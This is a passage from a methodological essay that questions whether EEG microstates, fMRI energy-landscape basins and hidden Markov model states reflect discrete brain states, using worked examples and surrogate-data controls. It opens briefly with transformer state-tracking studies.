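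In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to track which of 60 states was current and to write it out after each update. They replaced activations from one input with those from another and traced the task mainly to neurons in the late layers. Different inputs that led to the same state activated similar neurons, and different states activated distinguishable ones, with nearly 100 per cent accuracy on both measures. The replacement test adds causal evidence, which makes the finding stronger than clustering alone would. But the training text already contained labels for the 60 states, so the result does not show that a transformer would form discrete states without them.

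The untrained network remains an important control. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) clustered the activations of small transformers trained on sequences from a four-state hidden Markov model and compared the resulting transition matrix with the true one. When the symbols made the states easy to identify, the mismatch was 0.114 for trained transformers and 0.120 for untrained ones, where 0 is a perfect match. Shuffled labels gave 0.379, so a researcher who used only shuffling as a control would have credited training with structure that the untrained transformers also had. When the symbols were less informative, training reduced the mismatch from 0.271 to 0.221.

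## EEG microstates and their syntax

Researchers found clusters in untrained recurrent networks when they used them as a control. Neuroscientists cannot record an untrained brain, so they have to compare the states they find with artificial signals instead. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, usually hundreds of times a second, and many researchers reduce the recordings to a sequence of brief states called microstates. *EEG microstates as a tool for studying the temporal dynamics* (Michel and Koenig, 2017) describes a microstate as a pattern of voltages that stays stable for 60 to 120 milliseconds and then quickly changes to another.

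The idea of EEG microstates goes back to a 1987 paper by Dietrich Lehmann and colleagues. Lehmann's group later suggested that microstates might be "atoms of thought". Researchers call the rules about which microstate follows which "microstate syntax", and on this view they would be a kind of grammar of thinking.

### How a recording becomes a string of letters

The usual procedure has six steps:

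1. Filter the recording, often to frequencies between 2 and 20 Hz, and treat the voltages at each moment as a map of the scalp.
2. Compute the global field power of each map, which is the standard deviation of the voltages across the electrodes.
3. Keep the maps at the peaks of field power, where the signal stands out best from the noise.
4. Cluster these maps with a version of k-means that compares their shapes and ignores their strength and sign. The average map of each cluster becomes a template. Most studies use four templates, labelled A to D.
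5. Give every moment of the recording the label of the template that correlates best with its map. Some studies label only the peaks and put the boundaries halfway between them.
6. Smooth the labels by reassigning very short segments to a neighbouring microstate.

An oscillating source in the brain reverses the sign of its map twice per cycle. Because the clustering ignores sign, a microstate can last for several cycles of the alpha rhythm, the oscillation at about 10 Hz that dominates many recordings made with the eyes closed.

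### A reversed cycle in schizophrenia

Lehmann, Faber and colleagues (2004) were the first to report altered syntax in schizophrenia, in *EEG microstate duration and syntax in acute, medication-naïve, first-episode schizophrenia*. They compared 27 unmedicated patients with 27 matched controls from Osaka, Naples and Berlin, using about 37 seconds of resting EEG per person. They labelled the field-power peaks, merged successive peaks with the same label into one microstate, and counted the transitions between different labels.

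In the controls, A→C was more common than C→A, and D→A was more common than A→D. A weaker preference for C→D completed the cycle A→C→D→A. In the patients, all three preferences were reversed. Four-label stretches of the cycle made up 2.50 per cent of the controls' sequences, and stretches of the reversed cycle made up 2.10 per cent. In the patients, the figures were 2.76 and 3.47 per cent. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.031), but none of the three preferences was significant within the patient group alone. The evidence for a difference between the groups is therefore stronger than the evidence for a reversed cycle in patients.

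That the preferences form a loop adds little information, because every arrival at a label is matched by a departure, apart from the first and last labels of a recording. If A→C outnumbers C→A, the surplus has to return to A through the other labels, and with four labels there are few routes.

Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether the labels had any order at all. Their null hypothesis kept only the frequency of each label, P:

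expected share of X→Y = P(X) · P(Y) / (1 − P(X))

This formula is flawed when the frequencies are unequal. Suppose A and B each make up 20 per cent of the microstates, and C and D 30 per cent each. The formula then predicts that 20 per cent of transitions leave A but 22.1 per cent arrive there, which is impossible in a long sequence. If each new label were drawn at random with fixed weights, excluding repeats, A→B would make up 4.3 per cent of transitions, but the formula gives 5 per cent. With enough data, the test could reject even such a random sequence. The p-values of 0.0002 for controls and 0.0016 for patients are therefore weak evidence of syntax. This problem does not affect the comparison of directions, which does not use the formula.

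### A smooth signal with microstates and a syntax

A simple signal without states can produce both stable maps and a strict order. For example, two groups of nerve cells might oscillate at 10 Hz, each with its own fixed map on the scalp, while the electrodes record their sum. If the groups rise and fall together, the shape of the combined map never changes. If the second group lags a quarter of a cycle behind the first, the shape changes smoothly from one map to the other and back. A linear autoregressive rule with noise can sustain this cycle.

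Let template 1 be the first group's map and template 3 the second group's, with templates 2 and 4 as the two equal mixtures of those maps. If the groups are equally strong, the labels cycle through 1, 2, 3, 4, and each lasts 12.5 milliseconds. Template 3 never directly follows template 1. If the second group leads instead of lagging, the cycle runs backwards.

Suppose the second group is only a quarter as strong as the first. The order stays the same, but the durations change:

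| Template | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 65% | 14% | 7% | 14% |
| Length of each visit | 33 ms | 7 ms | 3 ms | 7 ms |

Field power peaks when the map looks like template 1, and the map's shape then changes 16 times more slowly than when field power is lowest. The map therefore seems to hold still around each peak and switch quickly in between. One continuous rotation produces this pattern here, even though researchers take it as the mark of a microstate.

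Real recordings also show gradual change. Mishra, Englitz and Cohen (2020), in *EEG microstates as a continuous phenomenon*, measured how far each moment's map lies from the microstate templates. The maps' distances to their own template largely overlapped with their distances to the others, whereas distinct microstates would put maps much closer to their own. In the lowest 15 per cent of the field power range, maps were often equally far from several templates. Separation was better at high field power but still weak, and some of the peaks that define the templates fell in the low range. How fast the maps changed also suggested gradual transitions.

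These results count against the winner-takes-all rule, which gives each moment exactly one label however close the second-best template comes. Michel and Koenig defend the rule as a basic assumption of the model, arguing that the brain can be in only one global state at a time and that the model treats whatever the winning template leaves unexplained as noise. But the brain could be in one global state at a time and still have a continuous range of possible states, just as a room has one temperature at a time although temperature varies continuously.

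### Smoothing, the number of maps and the unit of counting

In the example with unequal sources, deleting every segment shorter than 20 milliseconds would leave an unbroken run of template 1. The cycle would disappear, and the microstate would seem to last until noise changed the mixture. Such thresholds are common. *EEG Microstate Alterations in Anhedonia Subtypes of Major Depressive Disorder*, for instance, reports smoothing the labels and excluding segments shorter than 20 milliseconds before comparing transition probabilities. Haydock, Kadir and colleagues (2025), in *EEG microstate syntax analysis*, point out that smoothing replaces the best-fitting label with a worse one and can even overwrite the label at a field-power peak. Skipping the smoothing preserves the original order, but also the brief switches that noise causes.

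Labelling only the peaks has an even larger effect on duration. Lehmann and colleagues found just over 40,000 peaks in about 2,030 seconds of EEG, or one every 50 milliseconds. They merged these into just over 23,000 microstates, so the average microstate contained fewer than two peaks and lasted a little under 90 milliseconds. Assigning four equally common labels to the peaks at random would give runs averaging 1.33 peaks, or about 67 milliseconds, which is within the usual range of 60 to 120. Most of the typical duration therefore comes from the spacing of the peaks.

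A different procedure gives much shorter microstates. In *A Quantitative Comparison of Two Methods for Higher-Order EEG Microstate Syntax Analysis*, von Wegner, Hermann and colleagues (2026) also used four templates and recordings made with eyes closed, but labelled every sample and smoothed only lightly. Their healthy participants averaged 8,564 microstates in 200 seconds, or one every 23 milliseconds. The two studies also differ in participants and filters, but a fourfold difference in duration makes it hard to treat duration as a property of the brain alone.

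Researchers also have to choose the number of templates. Michel and Koenig recommend estimating it for each dataset, but acknowledge that the best number may be "a pragmatic compromise" and not the true number of clusters. In one dataset they review, four templates explained 69 per cent of the variance, and 15 were needed to explain about 80 per cent. In another, with 164 participants, seven templates were best by a combination of 11 criteria. This split template C into two, so any rule about C would have to be worked out again. Many researchers still fix the number at four so that they can compare results. *Different modes of stimulation at the Neiguan acupoint (PC6)* justifies using four maps by their frequency in earlier studies.

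Haydock and colleagues distinguish three ways of writing the sequence down. Suppose A lasts 100 milliseconds, C lasts 80 and D lasts 120, with two field-power peaks during D and one in each of the others:

| Unit of counting | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Event (each change of label) | ACD |
| Peak (each field-power peak) | ACDD |
| Clock (each sample, at 250 Hz) | 25 As, 20 Cs, 30 Ds |

In the clock sequence, persistence dominates the transition matrix and increases with the sampling rate, as it did for the autoregressive signal. The event sequence removes persistence, but brief errors then have a larger effect. If noise produces one sample of D in the middle of a run of C, only one label changes in the clock sequence, but the event sequence changes from C to CDC, which adds two transitions.

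Counting label changes can also make activity near the boundary between two templates look like syntax. In *Microsynt*, Artoni, Maillard and colleagues (2023) analysed six-label words in the EEG of 23 surgical patients before and during propofol anaesthesia. With the study's five templates, 5,120 words are possible without immediate repeats. Only 20 of them alternate between two labels, like ABABAB, but these loops occurred about ten times as often as expected. Loops between A and B were most prominent in awake patients, and loops between C and E in unconscious ones.

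A random walk also produces such loops. When it enters a region nine positions wide, it starts just inside the boundary and leaves through the same side nine times out of ten. In an event sequence, this looks like a strong tendency to return to the previous label. The surrogates that Artoni and colleagues used preserve only the label frequencies, so they lack this tendency. Comparing the data with them shows that the labels are not in random order, but it can't distinguish a transition rule in the brain from a continuous path that repeatedly crosses a boundary.

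### White noise and sliding windows

A related kind of EEG analysis clusters patterns of synchronization between electrodes instead of voltage maps. Betzel and colleagues used it in 2012 and reported transitions between states on a scale of about 100 milliseconds. Hlinka and Hadrava (2015), in *On the danger of detecting network states in white noise*, rebuilt their procedure and ran it on noise that was independent across channels and over time. They generated 100 samples, each representing five seconds of EEG with 20 channels and 2,500 time points. They filtered the samples into the same four frequency bands, measured synchronization between channels in sliding windows, and applied k-means.

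The noise produced "states" that lasted tens to hundreds of milliseconds, close to the published durations. As in the published results, the states were longer in the slow theta band and shorter in the fast beta band. Phase-randomized surrogates of a real EEG segment gave nearly the same durations, and their patchy patterns across time resembled the published ones more closely than the noise patterns did. Hlinka and Hadrava used ordinary k-means because the original description of the clustering method was not detailed enough to reproduce. They claim only that the evidence for the states may be insufficient, not that they have disproved them.

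Overlapping windows alone can create a timescale. If each value in a series of independent random values is replaced with the average of a window of 100 values, neighbouring windows share 99 values and their averages have a correlation of 0.99. When the averages are labelled as above or below the median, a label lasts 22 steps on average, compared with 2 for the original values. The simulated EEG has a 2-millisecond spacing, so 22 steps take 44 milliseconds. A window of 25 values gives runs of 11 steps, or 22 milliseconds. The filter has a similar effect because a signal limited to a narrow band of slow frequencies changes slowly, whatever the input.

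Eamonn Keogh and Jessica Lin showed that clustering sliding windows can fail in a related way. When a researcher cuts one long series into overlapping windows and clusters them by shape, the cluster centres tend to be smooth waves, almost regardless of the series. Each value passes through every position in the window, so the average of all the windows is nearly a flat line. The average of the cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, must be that same line. These smooth centres can look like recurring motifs even when the series has none.

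### Linear surrogates and the case for microstates

Early microstate researchers checked for artifacts by shuffling their data in time, which made the stable periods disappear. Michel and Koenig cite this as a sign that the periods are real properties of the EEG, but the test only shows that neighbouring maps resemble each other.

Linear surrogates are a much stricter control. Phase-randomized copies of a large set of EEG recordings have microstates with largely the same properties as the originals. Data from a linear autoregressive model of the EEG also give highly comparable microstates. Neither kind of data has any switching between states. The common clustering methods give virtually the same microstates, but they group the maps in similar ways, so their agreement is not evidence of states either.

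The main defence of microstates is that the same maps keep appearing. Michel and Koenig compare 22 studies with between 8 and 496 participants and between 16 and 204 electrodes. The four maps look very similar across studies, although C and D vary more than A and B. This is good evidence that the maps describe something stable about EEG, but not that the brain switches between them, because stable correlations between electrodes are enough to produce stable maps. One reason to expect such correlations is that the head spreads the voltage of any source over many electrodes, and people's heads have similar shapes. Michel and Koenig also mention work on standing waves over a sphere, whose principal patterns partly resemble the four maps.

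The four maps also explain 58 to 84 per cent of the variance in the studies that report it. This doesn't show that there are four states, because explained variance measures how well a few patterns approximate the data, and it can be higher for a continuum. In the example with two equally strong sources, the map rotates in two dimensions and spends equal time at every angle. It is never more than 22.5 degrees from one of the four templates, so the templates explain 95 per cent of the variance.

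Defenders can also point to differences between groups and tasks. Besides schizophrenia and anaesthesia, Haydock and colleagues describe a recurrent network that learned to use microstate sequences to tell rest from stress with 63 to 73 per cent accuracy. The average durations, frequencies and transition probabilities did not differ between conditions, so the network must have used some other feature of the sequences.

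The parameters of a linear signal can also differ between groups. If the rhythm in the example slows from 10 to 8 Hz, each label lasts 15.6 milliseconds instead of 12.5. If one source becomes weaker, its template covers less time, and if the lag between the sources changes sign, the syntax reverses. Such differences are common in patients. Lehmann and colleagues themselves call it well known that EEG power is distributed differently over the scalp in schizophrenia. *Within and Between Subject Spectral Fingerprints of EEG-Microstate Parameters* cites recent evidence that microstate measures vary within individuals with the strength of the alpha rhythm, although earlier studies found weak correlations or none.

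Microstate syntax may therefore be useful for diagnosis even if there are no microstates. To show that it reveals more than the spectrum and the correlations between channels, a researcher would have to make linear surrogates of each person's recording and check whether the groups differ more in the real recordings than in the surrogates.

### Higher-order syntax

Many researchers now look for rules that go back further than one label. Von Wegner and colleagues analysed 200 seconds of EEG from each of 24 healthy people and 25 people with Alzheimer's disease. One of their measures was the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next label when the last k labels are known:

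ER(k) = H(next label | last k labels)

For a first-order Markov chain, the entropy rate is the same for every k from 1 upwards, because labels before the most recent one don't help to predict the next. Von Wegner and colleagues compared each person's sequence with a surrogate that had the same label frequencies and transition matrix. For k from 2 to 6, the healthy participants' sequences had a lower entropy rate than the surrogates, whether they counted samples or events, so older labels did help to predict the next one. The patients' results were similar, although in their event sequences the difference began at k = 3.

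These surrogates are a stronger control than shuffled labels, but they test a different null hypothesis from linear surrogates of the voltages, because a first-order chain is itself a system with four discrete states. Rejecting it shows that the labels have a longer memory than the chain, and binning a smooth signal can create such memory. In the evenly rotating example, each label would last six or seven samples at 500 Hz, whereas a Markov surrogate with the same transition matrix would leave a label after a single sample 16 per cent of the time. The test would therefore find strong higher-order syntax in a signal with no states. To test against a continuous null, the researcher has to generate surrogate voltages, then filter, label and smooth them before computing the entropy.

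The results also depend on the measure. Sample entropy is based on how often two identical words, anywhere in a sequence, are followed by the same label. By this measure, the sample-by-sample sequences were less regular than their surrogates, although they had looked more regular by entropy rate. Von Wegner and colleagues suggest that slow changes during the recording, such as drowsiness, could explain the discrepancy.

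The two groups differed at every word length. The patients' sequences were more predictable than those of the healthy participants when counted by sample, but less predictable when counted by event. Von Wegner and colleagues attribute the first difference to the general slowing of EEG in Alzheimer's disease, and the second to a less orderly succession of active brain networks. Slowing could produce the first difference without discrete states. A less orderly succession of networks could explain the second, but so could a change in the correlations between channels. When the researchers measured each sequence relative to its own first-order level, they found no significant difference between the groups. The detectable differences were therefore in the overall level of randomness, not in the higher-order part of the syntax.

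In contrast, an earlier study by Tait and colleagues found that event sequences were less complex in Alzheimer's patients. It used 20 seconds of eyes-open EEG and only 250 labels per person. Short sequences bias these measures because the number of possible words grows quickly with word length. Four labels can form 2,916 seven-label event words. Von Wegner and colleagues had more than 8,000 events per person and still found that the entropy rate of first-order surrogates was too low at k = 5 and 6. Longer surrogates removed the bias.

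### Syntax during a task

In *Sequential syntax of EEG microstates captures the temporal dynamics of inhibitory control* (November 2026), Cano-Garcia, Guzmán-Díaz and colleagues applied syntax analysis to EEG recorded during a task in which people respond to some stimuli (Go) and hold back for others (NoGo). They recorded 30 healthy adults and used five templates, which explained 55 per cent of the variance. A sixth template would have raised this to 58 per cent, but one of the six maps looked like noise and three others resembled each other.

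The usual measures of duration, coverage and frequency did not differ between Go and NoGo trials. A search through 1,680 words of three to five labels also found nothing after correction for multiple tests, and neither did a comparison of the 20 possible transitions. The team then asked a narrower question: after a given pair of labels, does the next label differ between conditions? Between 100 and 500 milliseconds after the stimulus, three words stood out:

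| Word | Go | NoGo | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-D | 19.2% | 24.8% | 0.013 |
| B-A-D | 22.5% | 28.0% | 0.029 |
| E-A-D | 24.1% | 29.2% | 0.040 |

The percentages show how often D followed the first two labels. Cano-Garcia and colleagues interpret the words as routes towards D, which they link to inhibitory control. The word A-C-D looks like the cycle in the schizophrenia study, but the letters label different maps. Here, A resembles the standard map C, and C has no counterpart among the four standard maps.

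The p-values make the statistical support look stronger than it is. The team tested four possible successors for each of 20 pairs in this time window, making 80 comparisons, but corrected only for the four within each pair. A simple correction for all 80 would raise the smallest p-value to about 0.26. The test also treated occurrences pooled from 600 trials per condition as independent, although they came from the same 30 people. All three words end in D, and D was slightly more common in early NoGo trials overall, which could explain a small part of the effect.

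The team also compared typical label sequences between participants. On a scale where identical sequences score 1, the average similarity was between 0.33 and 0.35, compared with 0.27 to 0.28 after shuffling. The sequences therefore share an order in time, but this could arise without states. Each stimulus evokes a smooth wave of voltage at roughly the same time in everyone, and labelling that wave would produce similar sequences. The wave can also differ between Go and NoGo trials. A stricter control would add each condition's average response to linear noise with the spectrum and channel correlations of the real EEG, and then count the same words.

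## Brain scans thresholded into on and off

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through slow changes in blood oxygen. The scanner records an image of the whole brain, called a volume, every second or so, and researchers usually average the signal within chosen regions. In resting-state fMRI, participants have no task. Many researchers describe these recordings as a brain switching between a few states, and several teams have tested this description by running linear surrogates through the same analyses.

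### Sliding windows and co-activation patterns

The first such tests concerned sliding-window correlations. A researcher computes the correlation between every pair of regions within a window of about 40 seconds, moves the window along, and clusters the resulting correlation tables into states. *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* argues that sampling error largely accounts for the apparent changes, because the neural part of the signal lies mostly below 0.2 Hz and so provides at most about 16 independent values in 40 seconds. Even if two regions had a constant correlation of 0.3, 95 per cent of the estimates would fall between −0.23 and 0.69. In 2016, Timothy Laumann and colleagues obtained similar sliding-window results from real scans and from stationary Gaussian data with the same covariances and frequency spectra.

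Liégeois and colleagues then tested data from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. For most participants, they could not reject the hypothesis that a stationary, linear, Gaussian process produced the data. An autoregressive model also explained the changing correlations better than a popular model with discrete states.

Co-activation analysis keeps only the volumes in which a chosen region is unusually active and clusters them into patterns, without using windows. The original study found no distinct patterns in its artificial data, but it had simulated every point in the brain independently. Matsui, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *On co-activation pattern analysis and non-stationarity of resting brain activity*, used artificial data, or surrogates, with the same covariances as the real data. The resulting patterns matched the real ones about as well as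 two simulations matched each other. The transition matrices were harder to reproduce. Their correlation with the real matrix was 0.38 for surrogates that kept only the covariances, 0.84 for Laumann's surrogates, and about 0.96 for autoregressive and phase-randomized surrogates, which also keep the delayed relations between regions.

### From a scan to an energy landscape

Energy landscape analysis uses neither windows nor selected volumes. It borrows the Ising model from physics, which describes magnets as collections of units that each point up or down. *Energy landscape analysis of neuroimaging data (2016)* sets out the method:

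1. Label each region +1 when its signal is above its own average over time, and −1 otherwise. With N regions, each volume becomes one of 2ᴺ patterns.
2. Fit a pairwise maximum entropy model, which is the least structured distribution with the same average for each region and the same average product for each pair of regions as the data.
3. Find the patterns with lower energy than every pattern that differs from them in one region. These local minima are the states.
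4. Assign every other pattern to a state by repeatedly moving to the neighbouring pattern with the lowest energy. The patterns that lead to the same minimum form its basin.
5. Label each volume with its basin and count the transitions.

The model gives a pattern σ = (σ₁, …, σ_N) the probability

P(σ) = exp(−E(σ)) / Z, where E(σ) = −Σᵢ hᵢσᵢ − Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

Here hᵢ reflects how often region i is on, Jᵢⱼ reflects how strongly regions i and j tend to be on or off together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Low energy means that a pattern is common.

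Suppose three regions have Gaussian signals with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. The formula for three clipped Gaussian variables gives all three regions the same sign, +++ or −−−, with probability 0.25 each. The other six patterns share the remaining half equally. Every h is then zero and every J is 0.275:

| Pattern | Probability of each | Energy | Basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +++ | 0.250 | −0.82 | "on" |
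| ++−, +−+, −++ | 0.083 | 0.27 | "on" |
| +−−, −+−, −−+ | 0.083 | 0.27 | "off" |
| −−− | 0.250 | −0.82 | "off" |

The sequence +++, ++−, +−−, −−−, −−+, −++ therefore becomes on, on, off, off, off, on. The system must pass through patterns with an energy of 0.27 to get from one minimum to the other by changing one region at a time, so the energy barrier is 1.10. A researcher would picture the system as a ball that rests in one of two valleys and occasionally crosses the hill between them.

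The continuous signals have no such valleys. They form a single Gaussian cloud that is densest where all three regions are at their averages, which is where the eight patterns meet. The cloud is longest in the direction in which the regions rise and fall together, so the all-on and all-off patterns contain the most volumes.

The barrier also contains no information about time. Shuffling the volumes doesn't change how often each pattern occurs, so it doesn't change the landscape. If successive volumes in the example were independent, the system would switch basins at half of all steps despite the barrier.

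*Energy landscape analysis of neuroimaging data* acknowledges that binarization is "not readily justified" for continuous signals. It still defends the step because the binary model had predicted the brain's anatomical connections better than methods that use the continuous signals, and because adding a third level did not improve the results. These are reasons to use the model, but they do not show that brain regions are ever simply on or off.

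In a newer, related method, the units take any value between −1 and 1. *Functional connectivity-based attractor dynamics of the human brain* (Englert, Kincses and colleagues, 2026) calculates the connections between units from the inverse of the covariance matrix and looks for attractors, the patterns the model settles into. Gaussian noise with the same covariances would give the same attractors. Their number also depends on a scaling factor, and if that factor is small enough, only one remains. Finding several attractors is therefore weak evidence of states, and the model has to be judged by its predictions, which the paper tests on seven datasets.

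### Landscapes and transitions in surrogate scans

Hosaka and colleagues tested energy landscape analysis on one example dataset and then on scans of 1,002 people from the Human Connectome Project, recorded at one volume every 0.72 seconds. The model needs a lot of data, so they joined the scans of two people at a time, giving 501 samples of about 8,000 volumes each. They analysed three brain networks separately, with 7, 11 and 12 regions. Each sample has about 62 volumes for each of the 128 possible on-off patterns of 7 regions, but only about two for each of the 4,096 patterns of 12 regions.

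For every sample they made three kinds of surrogate. The first kept only the covariances between regions, with each volume independent of the last. The second came from a first-order autoregressive model, and the third from phase randomization. The table shows how strongly the surrogate results correlated with the real ones. The population figures are averages for the seven-region network:

| Result compared | Covariance only | Autoregressive | Phase-randomized |
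|---|---|---|---|
| Landscape, example | 0.845 | 0.827 | 0.835 |
| Landscape, 501 samples | 0.871 | 0.818 | 0.864 |
| Transitions, example, all entries | 0.138 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Transitions, example, off-diagonal | 0.773 | 0.697 | 0.953 |
| Transitions, population, real basins, all entries | 0.096 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Transitions, population, real basins, off-diagonal | 0.747 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Transitions, population, identical basins only, all entries | 0.113 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
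| Transitions, population, identical basins only, off-diagonal | 0.545 | 0.751 | 0.711 |

Covariances alone can reproduce most of the landscape, as the model's fitting method would suggest. The landscapes of real samples from different participants correlated at only 0.478 on average, so a sample's landscape resembled its own surrogate's much more than other people's.

The correlations of 0.99 and above for the transition matrices are less impressive than they look, because the large diagonal entries dominate them. Those entries are large because blood oxygen changes slowly compared with the 0.72 seconds between volumes, so most volumes stay in the same basin as the one before. Two four-basin matrices with 0.9 on the diagonal would correlate at 0.998 even if their off-diagonal entries were unrelated and varied around 0.033 with a standard deviation of 0.02.

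The off-diagonal entries show where the system goes when it leaves a basin. Even the covariance-only surrogates reproduced these entries fairly well, and in the example their correlation with the real data was higher than that of the autoregressive surrogates (0.773 versus 0.697). When volumes are independent, the chance of moving to a basin equals the share of time spent in it, so a correlation of this size mainly shows that the system moves more often to common basins. Hosaka and colleagues point out that the autoregressive surrogates' probabilities in the example were much closer to the real ones.

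The population results come from two procedures. In the first, the team labelled the surrogate volumes with the basins from the real data, and the off-diagonal correlation was about 0.96 for both the autoregressive and phase-randomized surrogates. This is good evidence that a linear process moves between given basins much as the brain signal does. The second procedure is stricter because it repeats the whole analysis on the surrogate and compares the matrices only if the basins match exactly. They matched in 32 of the 501 covariance-only surrogates, 17 of the autoregressive ones and 34 of the phase-randomized ones. Among these, the off-diagonal correlation was 0.751 for the autoregressive surrogates (standard deviation 0.31) and 0.711 for the phase-randomized ones (standard deviation 0.42).

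So the linear surrogates reproduced the movement between basins better than they reproduced the basins. It would help to know how often two surrogates of the same sample, or two scans of the same people, give identical basins. If identical basins are rare there too, the basins are too unstable for the mismatch to mean much.

### How thresholding changed the basins

In the example dataset, the real and surrogate data had the same local minima, but the surrogates had a much lower barrier between one pair of states and another, and two basins that were small in the real data were large in the surrogates. Hosaka and colleagues made the surrogates 100 times longer than the recording to reduce random error, and confirmed that the covariances matched almost perfectly. After they binarized both datasets, the covariances no longer matched.

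They then generated binary data directly, with the same averages and covariances as the binarized recording. The landscape, barriers and basins now matched almost perfectly. This was expected, because the model uses only those averages and covariances. The result shows where the mismatch came from but adds no evidence about the brain.

Hosaka and colleagues name binarization as a likely major cause and say that they do not have a clear mathematical account of what it emphasizes. Part of the answer is that thresholding keeps the sign of a signal and discards its size, so signals with equal correlations can differ afterwards. Here are three ways in which two signals can have a correlation of 0.5:

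| Source of the correlation | Correlation after binarizing |
|---|---|
| Both signals are Gaussian | 0.33 |
| Both switch together between +1 and −1, with separate Gaussian noise of variance 1 | 0.47 |
| Independent noise, except for large joint swings in 5 per cent of volumes | 0.05 |

A linear Gaussian surrogate of any of the three gives 0.33. If the real data had been Gaussian, binarizing would therefore not have separated them from the surrogates, apart from chance variation in a finite recording. The mismatch suggests that the scans are non-Gaussian in a way that the covariances do not show.

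If the three regions in the earlier example switched together as in the second row, the barrier would be 1.50 in the data and 1.10 in the surrogates. Hosaka and colleagues also found a lower barrier in the surrogates of their example. Shared switching could explain this difference, but other non-Gaussian shapes could also produce it, and one dataset is not enough to choose between them.

### Structure that the surrogates lacked

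Hosaka and colleagues also ran a topological analysis called Mapper on 100 participants to check that the surrogates differed from the scans. Mapper arranges the volumes on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. It then covers the plane with overlapping bins and clusters the volumes within each bin. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are connected if they share a volume.

The graphs of the real scans separated into several groups of nodes, while those of the autoregressive and phase-randomized surrogates formed one uniform group. The real graphs also had a larger share of nodes with more than 20 connections, a difference far too large to be chance. These differences are the study's clearest evidence that a linear Gaussian process does not fully describe resting fMRI.

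We would expect a brain with several states to produce several groups of similar volumes. But Mapper, like the energy landscape, ignores the order of the volumes. Shuffling them would not change its result, so the result cannot show that the brain switches between the groups. The team had also joined four sessions for each participant, and differences between sessions could create groups too.

The study compared only single transitions. Some claims about energy landscapes concern longer paths, such as moving between two major states through a minor one, and linear surrogates might not reproduce those. A researcher would have to compare these longer paths with surrogates too, because binning a linear signal also creates dependence on earlier labels.

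### Stationary systems with states

A stationary process can still switch between states, as Liégeois and colleagues explained. Stationarity concerns the probabilities over all the recordings a process could produce. A system that switches at random times can be stationary if its chance of being in each state is the same at every moment, as in a hidden Markov model that has settled into its long-run probabilities. Matsui and colleagues later wrote that if resting activity is stationary, the brain stays in a single state, but this does not follow.

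A system with two states can have the same autocorrelation as one without discrete states. Suppose a signal is always at +1 or −1 and keeps its value with probability 0.95 at each step. Values k steps apart then have a correlation of 0.9 to the power k, as in the autoregressive process with a = 0.9. In a clean recording, thresholding would distinguish the two signals, since the switching signal keeps its label with probability 0.95 at each step and its Gaussian surrogate with probability 0.856.

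Measurement noise can hide the difference. If we add independent Gaussian noise with four times the variance of the switching signal, the recording keeps its label with probability 0.566 and the surrogate with probability 0.558. Detecting this gap reliably would take more than 10,000 volumes, and Hosaka's samples had about 8,000, so the test would usually find no difference even though the system has two states by construction. Hosaka and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest using animal recordings with less noise, such as calcium imaging.

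When surrogates reproduce a result, the properties they preserve are enough to explain it. For the landscape these are mainly the covariances, and for the transitions they also include each volume's dependence on the previous one. Such a result gives no reason to prefer states over a continuous process. To argue that states are absent, a researcher would also have to simulate a switching system with realistic noise and show that the test would have detected it.

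Switching is only one of several possible reasons why surrogates fail to reproduce a result. Miller, Abrol and colleagues (2018) argue more broadly in *Resting-State fMRI Dynamics and Null Models* that recent null models are poorly matched to the hypotheses they are supposed to test.

### Useful features and sudden events

Defenders of these methods also cite evidence that the measures capture differences between people. In *Reliability of energy landscape analysis of resting-state functional MRI data*, Khanra, Nakuci and colleagues (2023) analysed data from eight people, each scanned for five hours over ten nights. Four common measures of the landscape were more consistent within a person than between people. The paper also lists studies that link such measures to fluid intelligence, autism, schizophrenia and epilepsy. As with EEG microstates, these findings support using the measures to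 describe individuals, but they are not evidence that the brain has discrete states, because linear signals can also differ between people.

Van De Ville and Liégeois (2024), in *Dynamic functional connectivity to tile the spatiotemporal mosaic of brain states*, compare a null model to a robotic hand that can make every movement of a human one. The human hand's movements do not stand out from the robot's, but we can still use them to learn when the person grasped something. Similarly, a brain pattern that also appears in surrogate data from a null model may still reflect attention or arousal. They recommend testing this with films, since a meaningful pattern should appear in different viewers at the same moments. Such synchrony could validate the pattern, but it would not show that the pattern is a discrete state, because a smooth response to the film would also be synchronized across viewers.

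They also describe a measure that does distinguish scans from phase-randomized surrogates. It estimates the neural activity behind the slow blood response, assuming that this activity changes at only a few moments, and then detects sudden jumps. Large jumps are common in real scans and extremely rare in the surrogates. The assumption favours jumps, but it applies equally to the surrogates, so it cannot explain the difference alone. These jumps are better evidence of abrupt events than a transition matrix is, provided that head movement does not cause them. Van De Ville and Liégeois add that surrogates built from random blocks of constant activity would remove the difference. Such surrogates contain abrupt changes themselves, so a match with them would not be evidence against switching.

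A more direct test is to compare how well each kind of model predicts the next volume. *Evaluating State-Transition Models in Short Resting-State fMRI with Continuous-Dynamics Controls* (Volkov, Maximov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 270 people. A continuous autoregressive model predicted better than a discrete-state hidden Markov model in 160 of 184 longer recordings and 60 of 86 shorter ones. However, preprocessing can reverse the result. In 72 simulations of continuous activity, changing only the filter applied during testing raised the number that favoured discrete states from 2 to 68.

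## Hidden Markov models and the choice between steps and ramps

A hidden Markov model needs no thresholds, so it may seem to avoid the problems of binning. But the model assumes from the start that states exist. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, write its central assumption in this form:

p(x(t) | s(t) and everything earlier) = p(x(t) | s(t))

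Here x(t) is the observation and s(t) is the latent state. While the state stays the same, the model treats every observation as an independent draw from one fixed distribution. It can therefore represent a lasting change in the signal, even a gradual one, only as a change of state.

### A ramp divided into states

Suppose a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 10 during a recording, and each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. This signal has no states. A model with K states fits it best by dividing the rise into K equal stretches, and the variance of the values within each stretch is

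1 + (10/K)²/12

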